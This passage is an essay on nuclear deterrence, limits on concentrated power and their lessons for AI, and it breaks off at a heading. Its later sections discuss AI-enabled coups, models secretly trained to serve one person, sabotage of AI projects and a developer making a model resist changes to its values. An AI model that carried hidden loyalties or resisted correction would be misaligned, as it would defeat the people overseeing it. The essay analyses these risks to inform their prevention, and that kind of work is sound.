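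The history of printing doesn't show what happens when a technology is widely available and a single misuse can kill a million people, because no one could do that with a book. If AI ever gives people that power, a society might not recover from a mistake in time to learn from it.

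## Whether nuclear weapons in several hands kept the peace

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Political scientists disagree about whether the weapons themselves kept the peace or the world was lucky. Their disagreement is the closest precedent for the debate over whether several holders of a catastrophic technology will restrain one another.

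### Waltz's case for slow spread

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the world would be safer if more countries gradually got the bomb. Governments that go to war, he reasoned, usually expect to win with losses they can bear, and ordinary wars are so unpredictable that both sides can expect this at once. In 1914 France and Germany both hoped for victory, although both thought their forces were evenly matched. A government that faces nuclear weapons knows that the enemy could destroy its cities even while losing. It therefore doesn't have to predict how a campaign will go, and it hardly matters whether it would lose two cities or ten.

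Waltz distinguished defence, which keeps an attack from succeeding, from deterrence, which discourages an attack by threatening to punish it. Nuclear weapons make deterrence easy because a country can punish an attacker without first winning the war.

However, a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker might expect it not to retaliate. Waltz replied that no government would risk its own cities on that expectation. The mere possibility of retaliation is enough, so a small force can deter a large one. An attacker would have to be sure of destroying every warhead, and in 1962 American air commanders would not promise to destroy more than 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

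Waltz thought the same logic would restrain weak or reckless rulers. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, slaughtered his own people but stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Waltz argued that such rulers don't need to calculate carefully, because even an erratic one wants a country left to rule. He used Libya as an example in 1981. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he later wrote that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one.

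Waltz qualified his argument. He opposed a rapid spread, because governments need time to learn how to live with the weapons. He thought deterrence would not cover disputed land, since nobody would believe a threat to risk national suicide over it. He accepted that a small nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but thought the great powers would stay out and the world would survive.

### Sagan's reply

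Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, thinks Waltz mistook what sensible states ought to do for what real states will do. In a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), his book-length debate with Waltz, he argues that nuclear weapons are looked after by large organisations, which follow routines, protect their budgets and hide their mistakes. Sagan therefore doubts that they will reliably do the three things deterrence requires: hold back from attacking a rival that is still building its first weapons, keep their own weapons safe from surprise attack, and prevent accidental or unauthorised launches.

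Military officers, he argues, tend to think war is inevitable and would rather fight it while they are ahead. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. Imagining how he would justify this to Christ, he said, "I think I could explain to Him that I had saved civilization." President Truman's administration fired him, but the head of the air force was still recommending an attack in the mid-1950s. President Eisenhower refused, asking a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

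Elected leaders do not always know what their generals are planning. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise near the Pakistani border with about 250,000 troops. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, cites evidence that the army chief hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. One of the generals involved later wrote that the prime minister had not known about the plan. India has a strong tradition of civilian control, so Sagan expects worse where soldiers run the government.

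Waltz thought any state could hide a few warheads, because they are small and easy to move. Sagan found that routine military practices often reveal hidden weapons. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to a submarine base through a secret undersea cable, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near it. American sailors found the cable and tapped it. Soviet road crews built unusually wide curves for the lorries that carried long missiles, which showed American analysts where the missiles were. Pakistani crews later made the same mistake.

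### The near misses

Some of Sagan's best evidence about accidents comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The US air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody had considered that Soviet observers might notice the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. Two days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had put a training tape into the live system, and the officers realised this only after there was no explosion.

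Safety measures can create danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling over its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken link. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked to the air force like proof of an attack.

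Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more trouble. Many of them share a border with their main enemy, so they would have only a few minutes to check a warning of attack. Their weapons may also be cruder. An inspector who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War said a rifle bullet could have set the weapon off.

Iraq also shows why a leader's caution may not be enough to prevent war. Saddam Hussein feared that an attack would kill him before he could give orders, so he let officers fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear bomb had hit Baghdad. During the war, American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington about it. Iraqi officers could likewise have mistaken an explosion in Baghdad for a nuclear one. Saddam may have been as afraid of retaliation as Waltz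 supposed, but his fear of losing control made an accidental war more likely.

None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. A supporter of Waltz can say that the high stakes made people careful, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning to be false in 1983. But the training tape got into the live system by mistake, and fear of retaliation doesn't prevent mistakes nobody has foreseen. The American record also supports Sagan's view that much depends on civilian control of the armed forces, an internal check that Madison would have recognised.

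### The war over Kargil

In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Devin Hagerty published a study concluding that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other". In May 1999 Indian intelligence found Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than 1,000 soldiers died before Pakistan agreed in July to withdraw.

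Sagan argues that nuclear weapons may have encouraged Pakistan to start the fighting. Its senior officers apparently thought they could seize territory safely because India would not dare to escalate. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. If neither side will risk a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small one. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was less confident and said he was trying to avoid nuclear war. His decision to withdraw helped bring about the military coup that removed him that October.

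Kargil disproves Hagerty's rule, but it is less damaging to Waltz's 1981 argument. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and Waltz had said that deterrence would not protect disputed land. India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, which suggests that fear of escalation limited the war. But India also prepared tanks for an attack elsewhere along the border, and its officers believed Pakistan had begun to ready its nuclear forces.

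India concluded that its threats had made Pakistan retreat, while Pakistan's new military rulers said that Sharif had lost his nerve. Each government could therefore expect the other to back down next time. In May 2025 the two countries fought again for four days, and this time India struck targets well inside Pakistan.

### How little a quiet record proves

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is a little harsh on Waltz, who never said nuclear war was impossible. But his supporters do rely on the long peace as evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how weak that evidence is.

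The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so at least two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear exchange. Suppose the risk of an exchange is the same every year, p, and independent of other years. The chance of 77 years without one is then (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%. The record therefore cannot exclude a yearly risk of up to 3.8% at the 95% confidence level.

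| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of an exchange in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The 3.8% figure is the highest risk that fits the record, not the most likely one. A risk of 0.1% fits better, but the record alone is not enough to determine which is right. The evidence on newer rivals is even weaker. India and Pakistan have gone 28 years since their 1998 tests without a nuclear exchange, but that is too short a period to rule out a yearly risk of about 10%.

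The assumptions are also too simple. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other years, and it may have changed as more states got the bomb. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would have left few people to study the record, so survivors will tend to see a quieter history than the risk would suggest. Near misses add some information, although nobody knows how close any of them came to war. If a serious false alarm happened every five years and one in 100 led to war, the yearly risk would be 0.2%.

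Even a very low risk would not prove that nuclear weapons had caused the peace. Waltz attributed the peace both to the weapons and to the dominance of only two powers. With two great powers, each knows who its enemy is and can judge that enemy's strength without guessing what allies will do. The Soviet collapse in 1991 ended that arrangement and no war between great powers followed, which supports the view that the weapons helped keep the peace. However, Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world with several regional nuclear rivalries may be much harder to manage than the Cold War was.

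### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. To keep it stable, they want states to be open about their projects and to understand in advance how the others would escalate.

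MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM does not mainly depend on retaliation, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. Under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival had finished building anything. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear site is a closer parallel. Waltz thought the raid had made Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. He added that an attacker who does not destroy a programme completely must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Sagan's evidence raises a different concern, that officers who favour striking early might press for sabotage too soon.

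Another difference is that self-protection makes the nuclear balance more stable but undermines MAIM. When a nuclear state hides its missiles, a surprise attack on it becomes less tempting. MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to sabotage, yet every government has a reason to protect its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hatz describes an earlier suggestion by Baum and colleagues that states threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. Rivals who believed such threats would hesitate to carry out the sabotage that MAIM requires.

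AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that attempts to build superintelligence will create these tensions anyway, because any great power would try to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage. Rules might then make the sabotage less dangerous. The claim about motives is plausible, and states have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. But a government that wants to stop a rival may not be able to do so in time.

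### Whether AI meets the conditions for deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear limits that rivals must not cross, good visibility, and attacks that victims can trace.

Visibility matters most, because MAIM depends on rivals acting before the dangerous system exists. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the plan assumes outsiders can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but an AI company may make a breakthrough without changing how its data centre looks from outside. Counting chips might reveal a project that depended on a huge new data centre, but probably not one that depended on a better algorithm.

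Nuclear deterrence also does not require governments to know a rival's strength precisely. Waltz argued that a new missile does not make an enemy's old ones useless, because missiles do not have to fight each other. AI systems might have to fight each other, for instance if one side used them to break into networks defended by the other side's AI. A small lead could then matter a great deal, and a government would have to judge its size precisely.

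Deterrence normally requires the victim to know who attacked. Waltz thought even an anonymous nuclear attack would be too risky, because the attacker could not be sure of staying hidden. Sabotage of an AI project is easier to hide, and training runs sometimes fail on their own. A government that mistook sabotage for an ordinary fault would lose time but would not learn that it should stop. If it did suspect sabotage, it might blame the wrong country.

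If the threat is a bid for world dominance, AI comes closest to meeting the condition of having few holders. Only about half a dozen companies train frontier models, mostly in the United States and China. The condition is not met for dangers that anyone with an open-weight model could cause. Waltz's argument relies on rulers having cities to lose and on other governments knowing where to find those rulers. Neither is true of someone who wants to release a virus and doesn't mind dying. His argument for spreading nuclear weapons slowly among states therefore does not support spreading an equally destructive technology among millions of people.

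False alarms would also be harder to recognise than they were in 1962. The officers who heard that a missile was about to hit Tampa soon learned that the report was wrong, because no explosion followed. A government that hears that a rival is weeks away from superintelligence has no equally quick way to check. It may lose its last chance to act if it waits, but if it strikes, it may attack a nuclear power over a false report.

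## What restrains people who hold concentrated power

Rivals can restrain a powerful ruler, and so can the people who carry out the ruler's orders, because nobody can police a country or fight a war alone. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made this argument in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and borrows the rest from the people he oppresses. If they stop supporting him, La Boétie argued, he will fall like a huge statue that has lost its base, even if nobody attacks him.

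La Boétie also explained why people go on serving. Five or six men have access to the tyrant and share his profits. They control 600 others, who control 6,000 more, and everyone in this chain has a job or a favour to lose.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs about who has a right to rule and whether obedience benefits them. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his guards. Hobbes had written that covenants are only words unless force backs them, and Hume in effect replied that a ruler depends on other people to supply that force.

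### Orders that people refused, and one they obeyed

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Local officials asked Berlin what to do, got no clear answer and held their forces back. A month later a party spokesman announced by mistake that East Germans could cross the border immediately. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one Berlin crossing, kept telephoning his superiors as the crowd grew. None gave him a usable order, and he opened the gate. Jäger and the Leipzig officials would not take responsibility for starting to shoot, though they were hardly rebels. The Soviet Union's decision to keep its troops in their barracks also mattered.

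In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, gathered his supporters at the republic's parliament building. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the building, but the unit's officers refused and other commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed the next day.

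Each commander in Moscow had to guess which side the others would take, since nobody wants to join a coup that is about to fail. Political scientists therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. One officer's refusal can change many minds at once if other officers hear about it.

A general's refusal to obey did not stop the army from attacking protesters in Beijing in 1989. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, would not lead his troops against them. The government removed him, and a court later sent him to prison. His army went in under other officers, along with units from distant provinces, and on the night of 3 June troops began shooting their way towards Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

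Xu's case suggests that a refusal restrains a ruler only if the ruler can't easily find someone else. Suppose a leader needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If the leader can replace each refuser once, with an officer equally likely to obey, the chance of having an obedient officer in all ten posts rises to about 66%.

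Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, restrained his government in a different way. In September 1983, his satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov would not have ordered a response himself, but his job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false warning. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. Still, he could question whether the warning made sense, even though the system had marked it as reliable.

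### Whether constrained rulers govern better

People who refuse orders can stop a disaster, but a government also needs restraint in routine matters such as taxing and borrowing. Hobbes thought a king would treat his subjects well because their wealth was his. Economists who have looked for evidence of this in the historical record have mostly found the opposite.

Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer, in *Princes and Merchants* (1993), sorted the regions of western Europe between 1000 and 1800 by whether an absolute ruler governed them, and compared how the population of each region's large cities changed. An absolutist region lost about 100,000 city dwellers per century relative to a region without such a ruler. De Long and Shleifer suspected that taxation was the cause. A prince who wants as much revenue as possible, and who may not live to see the damage, will tax trade more heavily than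 merchants would tax themselves.

The main weakness is that there were few regions to compare, and classifying their governments took judgement. The regions also differed in other ways, since England and the Netherlands had Atlantic ports as well as constrained governments. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found in 2005 that much of Europe's later growth came from places with Atlantic trade, especially where rulers already faced limits. Constraints may therefore have helped mainly by letting merchants take advantage of that trade.

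Putting merchants in charge did not always help either. The political scientist David Stasavage found in 2014 that self-governing European cities at first grew faster than other cities but later grew more slowly. He suspected that the guilds that ran them had shut out newcomers, much as the London printers did.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) concludes that limits on the English king made his promises believable, and therefore made his government richer. English kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors, who had no way to make him pay. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not raise taxes or borrow without Parliament, where many lenders had friends or seats. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell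 from 14% in 1693 to 3% by 1739.

Later work weakened this argument without refuting it. If property had become much safer in 1688, private lenders and landowners should have accepted lower returns too. Gregory Clark found no break at the revolution in returns on land and private loans between 1540 and 1800. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the interest rates the government paid stayed high for decades and jumped whenever Britain went to war. Parliament's control probably helped the state borrow, but the benefit came slowly, and it may have done little for everyone else.

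The best modern evidence comes from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), in which Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson followed about 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared countries that became democratic with others whose economies had been on a similar path, because dictatorships often fall during recessions and some of the growth afterwards is only recovery. Becoming democratic raised income per person by about 20% over the next 25 years.

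That figure depends on how well a country's earlier income predicts what its income would have been without democracy. Markus Eberhardt, who allowed the effect to differ from country to country, later estimated an average effect closer to 10%. Some unelected governments, such as Singapore's and China's, have also presided over very fast growth.

Together, the studies give moderate support to the view that people do better under constrained rulers. They provide little evidence about rare catastrophic decisions, because growth figures would not reveal the risk from a ruler who is free to start a nuclear war but unlikely to do so. In all of the studies, the government also needed taxpayers, lenders and traders, so its critics had taxes, loans or trade to withhold.

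### Soldiers, civilians and the atomic bomb

In October 1945 the War Department sent Congress a bill to govern atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have created a part-time commission of nine and a powerful administrator, and serving military officers could have held these posts. Scientists who broke its secrecy rules would have faced long prison sentences. May's committee tried to finish its hearings in a single day.

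Leo Szilard and other scientists from the bomb project went to Washington to fight the bill. President Truman had supported it but came to dislike how little control it gave the president over the commission. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time civilian commissioners whom the president could dismiss. News of the Soviet spy ring nearly defeated McMahon's bill in February, and senators who wanted a larger military role added a liaison committee of officers and stricter secrecy. Truman signed the amended bill on 1 August 1946.

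Under the McMahon Act, the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned the bombs as well as the factories, and the armed forces could receive bombs only if the president ordered it. Truman did not hand over any nuclear cores until 1951, during the Korean War. But the act settled only whether civilians or the military held the weapons, and it left the decision to use them with the president alone.

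### The president's sole authority

The US president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. He told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, telling David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, "this isn't a military weapon". The generals who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the following years needed an elected leader's consent and did not get it.

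Long-range missiles were another reason for the same rule. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine might take half that. After officers had detected the launch and briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire American missiles before they were destroyed in their silos. Congress could not meet in that time. Requiring several people to agree might also tempt an enemy to kill or isolate one of them.

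This argument is reasonable for answering an attack, though a president could wait, because American submarines would survive to retaliate. It is much weaker for starting a nuclear war. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Opponents of a limit reply that allies rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if they are losing a conventional war, and that an enemy would take the threat less seriously if carrying it out required a vote.

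The armed forces have checks against almost everyone except the president. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, so neither can start a war alone. But they are trained to carry out a valid order quickly. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command missile crews, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force discharged him. In 2017 the general in charge of American nuclear forces, John Hyten, said that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would not carry it out. Officers' willingness to refuse may restrain a president, but it depends on a few of them judging the law correctly within minutes.

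The literary scholar Elaine Scarry called this arrangement a form of monarchy in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that under the US Constitution, Congress must consent to a war by declaring it, and many citizens must consent by being willing to fight it. Soldiers who think a war is unjust can desert, strike or fight badly. A nuclear launch needs neither Congress nor an army, so a president can kill millions of foreigners without asking anyone. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons and democracy cannot coexist, and that the weapons must be eliminated.

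The word "monarchy" is partly unfair, because presidents face elections and serve limited terms, and Congress decides whether to pay for the weapons. Presidents have also fought long conventional wars since 1942 without a declaration, so nuclear weapons are not the only reason Congress lost control over war. Her point about soldiers is harder to dismiss. The standing army that Brutus feared still needed soldiers, and nuclear weapons reduce that need. A law requiring Congress to approve first use would restore the need for Congress's consent, but not for soldiers' consent.

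Gibbons compares the president with the heads of frontier AI companies, who also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. It fails in other respects. A president's order could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it. Releasing a product that the public can use and improve also has no equivalent with nuclear weapons.

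The heads of AI companies face more restraints than a president with a launch code does. They need investors and customers, and they must obey courts. The government can also intervene, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Company heads also need their staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had the kind of power La Boétie described, but they used it to defeat the board, which was supposed to restrain Altman. A company whose AI did most of the research would have less to fear from a walkout, whether the staff were supporting their leader or opposing him.

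### Replacing the people who could refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in seizing a country. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. But coups elsewhere have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. If robots and drones could replace those battalions, a leader could seize power without persuading anyone to help.

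The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, able to outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Forethought describes three dangers that such AI would create:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey him. If its developers train it to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, it might carry out an illegal order.
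- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems train later models to serve him covertly. An army might buy those models years afterwards and fail to find the fault.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have much better AI than anyone else, and use it to hack the army's machines or build weapons of their own.

AI that is openly loyal to a ruler is the most familiar danger, since rulers have always wanted obedient guards. Secret loyalty in AI has no good historical parallel in scale, because one spy can betray a regiment, but a hidden instruction in a widely used model would affect every machine that runs it. Using several suppliers would reduce this danger, but only if they had not trained their models with the same compromised system.

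A ruler might also escape restraint without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people's interests largely because they needed people's participation. A state that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. No one has to plan this, because each company and government replaces people for its own reasons, and any that hold back lose to competitors. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar case about the rich and powerful, who accepted welfare states partly to avert revolution and might stop paying for them once they needed neither workers nor soldiers. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Oil states are a partial precedent, since many can pay for an army without taxing their people much,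 and they have often been undemocratic.

The lenders North and Weingast describe could restrain the English Crown because it wanted their money. In either scenario, a modern legislature might keep every legal power that Parliament won in 1688 and still have little that the government wanted.

### How far surveillance and automation can go

AI can monitor a ruler's subordinates before it is able to replace them. Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials have often protected democracy by delaying orders, leaking documents and refusing to cooperate. AI could help a ruler find these officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Officials strongly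 disliked the system and still had enough power to resist it, so local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

Rulers have usually had to choose between able subordinates who might overthrow them and loyal ones who govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think that rulers who used AI to escape this choice would instead depend on a small group of engineers, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. A ruler can't easily judge technical work, so an engineer who favoured a rival could delay a warning or switch off a camera system at a critical moment. Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from American companies, and the US government could cut off the service.

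This objection is a good one while AI needs people to maintain it. But that need helps a ruler's rivals more than it protects the public, since a few well-placed engineers might sell their loyalty or seize power themselves. The objection would also be much weaker if AI could maintain and retrain itself, as one researcher told Gunitsky it soon would.

Surveillance also makes mistakes. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million adults are plotting against the government, and an AI system identifies 90% of plotters while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. The ruler can make the system flag fewer people, but it will then miss more plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers cannot avoid this trade-off and that China has swung between the two errors, tightening its controls and then abruptly loosening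 them. More accurate systems would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Someone must also act on what the system finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a ruler who sees a protest coming still needs police to stop it, and the police can shirk or change sides. In Leipzig, local officials would still have had to decide whether to shoot, even with better cameras. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) observes that AI also gives citizens new ways to organise and expose corruption. These are strong reasons to doubt that today's AI makes any dictator secure, but they offer less reassurance about a future in which machines do the policing as well as the watching.

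### Estimates of who might take control

In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter published rough probabilities for the ways a very small group might take over. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), the author's repost on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate falls to about 11.5%, before adding any risk from cases where either fails. The author also says the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The numbers are useful for comparing one route with another, but they are not measurements.

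Most of the risk in these estimates involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The author expects a company's own government to stand in its way, as in Forethought's world-government scenario. This ranking is a problem for anyone who wants a government to take over AI development to restrain the companies.

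The low figure for companies depends on governments staying strong enough to stop them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that armies will eventually depend on AI for defence against other armies' AI. She thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI began improving itself very quickly. A government whose defences ran on that company's models might be unable to use force against it. For now, a government can turn to another supplier.

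### Teaching AI to refuse

If machines replace the people who could refuse orders, developers could try to build machines that refuse them too. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, decline to help with coups and refuse to plant secret loyalties in other models. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* adds that several people should have to authorise important actions, and that AI systems with different allegiances might check one another, as Madison wanted officials to do.

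Anthropic has adopted a version of the first idea. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, says that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed "many hands" to help them. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request.

A reliable refusal of this kind could be harder to overcome than a human one. The Chinese government replaced Xu with another general, but replacing one copy of a model with another would change nothing. The leader would have to retrain the model or find a different one, which takes time and expertise and might alert others. But because copies tend to make the same choices, an argument that persuaded one to obey would probably work on all of them. The Soviet plotters in 1991 would have had to persuade each commander separately.

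It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the information to judge. A dishonest leader could use AI to prepare a convincing legal case for a coup. Petrov's decision was harder still, because no law could settle whether the satellites were right. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. An AI trained on past false alarms might have detected the error faster than Petrov did, but it might also have accepted the satellites' warning, and a system that treated every warning as suspect would be useless in a real attack.

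A deeper objection is that somebody must choose the AI's values. Soldiers get their values from their families, religions and schools, and no commander chose all of them. A model's developer chooses what the model will refuse and can change that later. If a company chooses the values, the army's machines will follow the company's view of the law, which is close to the private veto that the Department of War said it would not accept. If the president chooses them, the machines will restrain everyone except the president.

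Congress or a court, rather than the developer, could set the rules a model follows, and changing them could require several bodies to agree. That would give more people a say, but only if they could verify what the developer had trained the model to do. A developer could also make the model resist any change to its values. A corrupt leader then couldn't rewrite them, but nobody could correct them if they turned out to be wrong.

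Keeping people in some of the posts where refusal matters most would avoid part of this problem. For example, an army could require human crews for any weapon it used inside its own country, even if machines were cheaper and quicker. The crews might obey a bad order, as the troops in Beijing did. But a leader would need their cooperation and could not read a file of instructions to learn in advance whether they would obey.

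## How much a historical analogy can prove

What Soviet officers did in Moscow in 1991 is evidence about AI only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Studies by political scientists and psychologists, mostly of decisions about war, have found that people often judge such similarities badly.

### The comparisons behind the Vietnam War

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send 100,000 American troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, spoke against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" In Munich in 1938, Britain and France had agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Second World War began within a year. Lodge inferred that doing too little in Vietnam would lead to a third world war.

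The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, uses this meeting to introduce a dispute about such remarks. Sceptics think leaders choose a policy first and then look for a precedent that will sell it. Khong argues that leaders also use precedents to work out what is happening and what to do about it. He read declassified documents, interviewed many of the officials, and counted the precedents they used in public and in private. He then compared the lessons officials drew from the main precedents with the options Johnson had:

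- Munich was a reason to fight, but it gave little guidance on how.
- Korea, where American troops had defended the South against the North from 1950 to 1953, was a reason to send soldiers and expect success. It was also a reason for restraint, because China had entered that war when American forces approached its border.
- Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was a reason to stay out.

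Johnson sent troops to Vietnam but rejected the much heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. Khong thinks the Korean War analogy influenced the decision most because it best fits both choices. The Munich analogy might have been enough to win public support for the war, but it can't explain why Johnson rejected the heavier bombing.

But Johnson could have feared China without thinking about Korea, and officials may have found the Korean precedent convincing because they were already determined to contain communism. Khong has good evidence that officials reasoned from precedents in private, but it is harder to show that the precedents changed their decisions.

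### Experiments on comparisons

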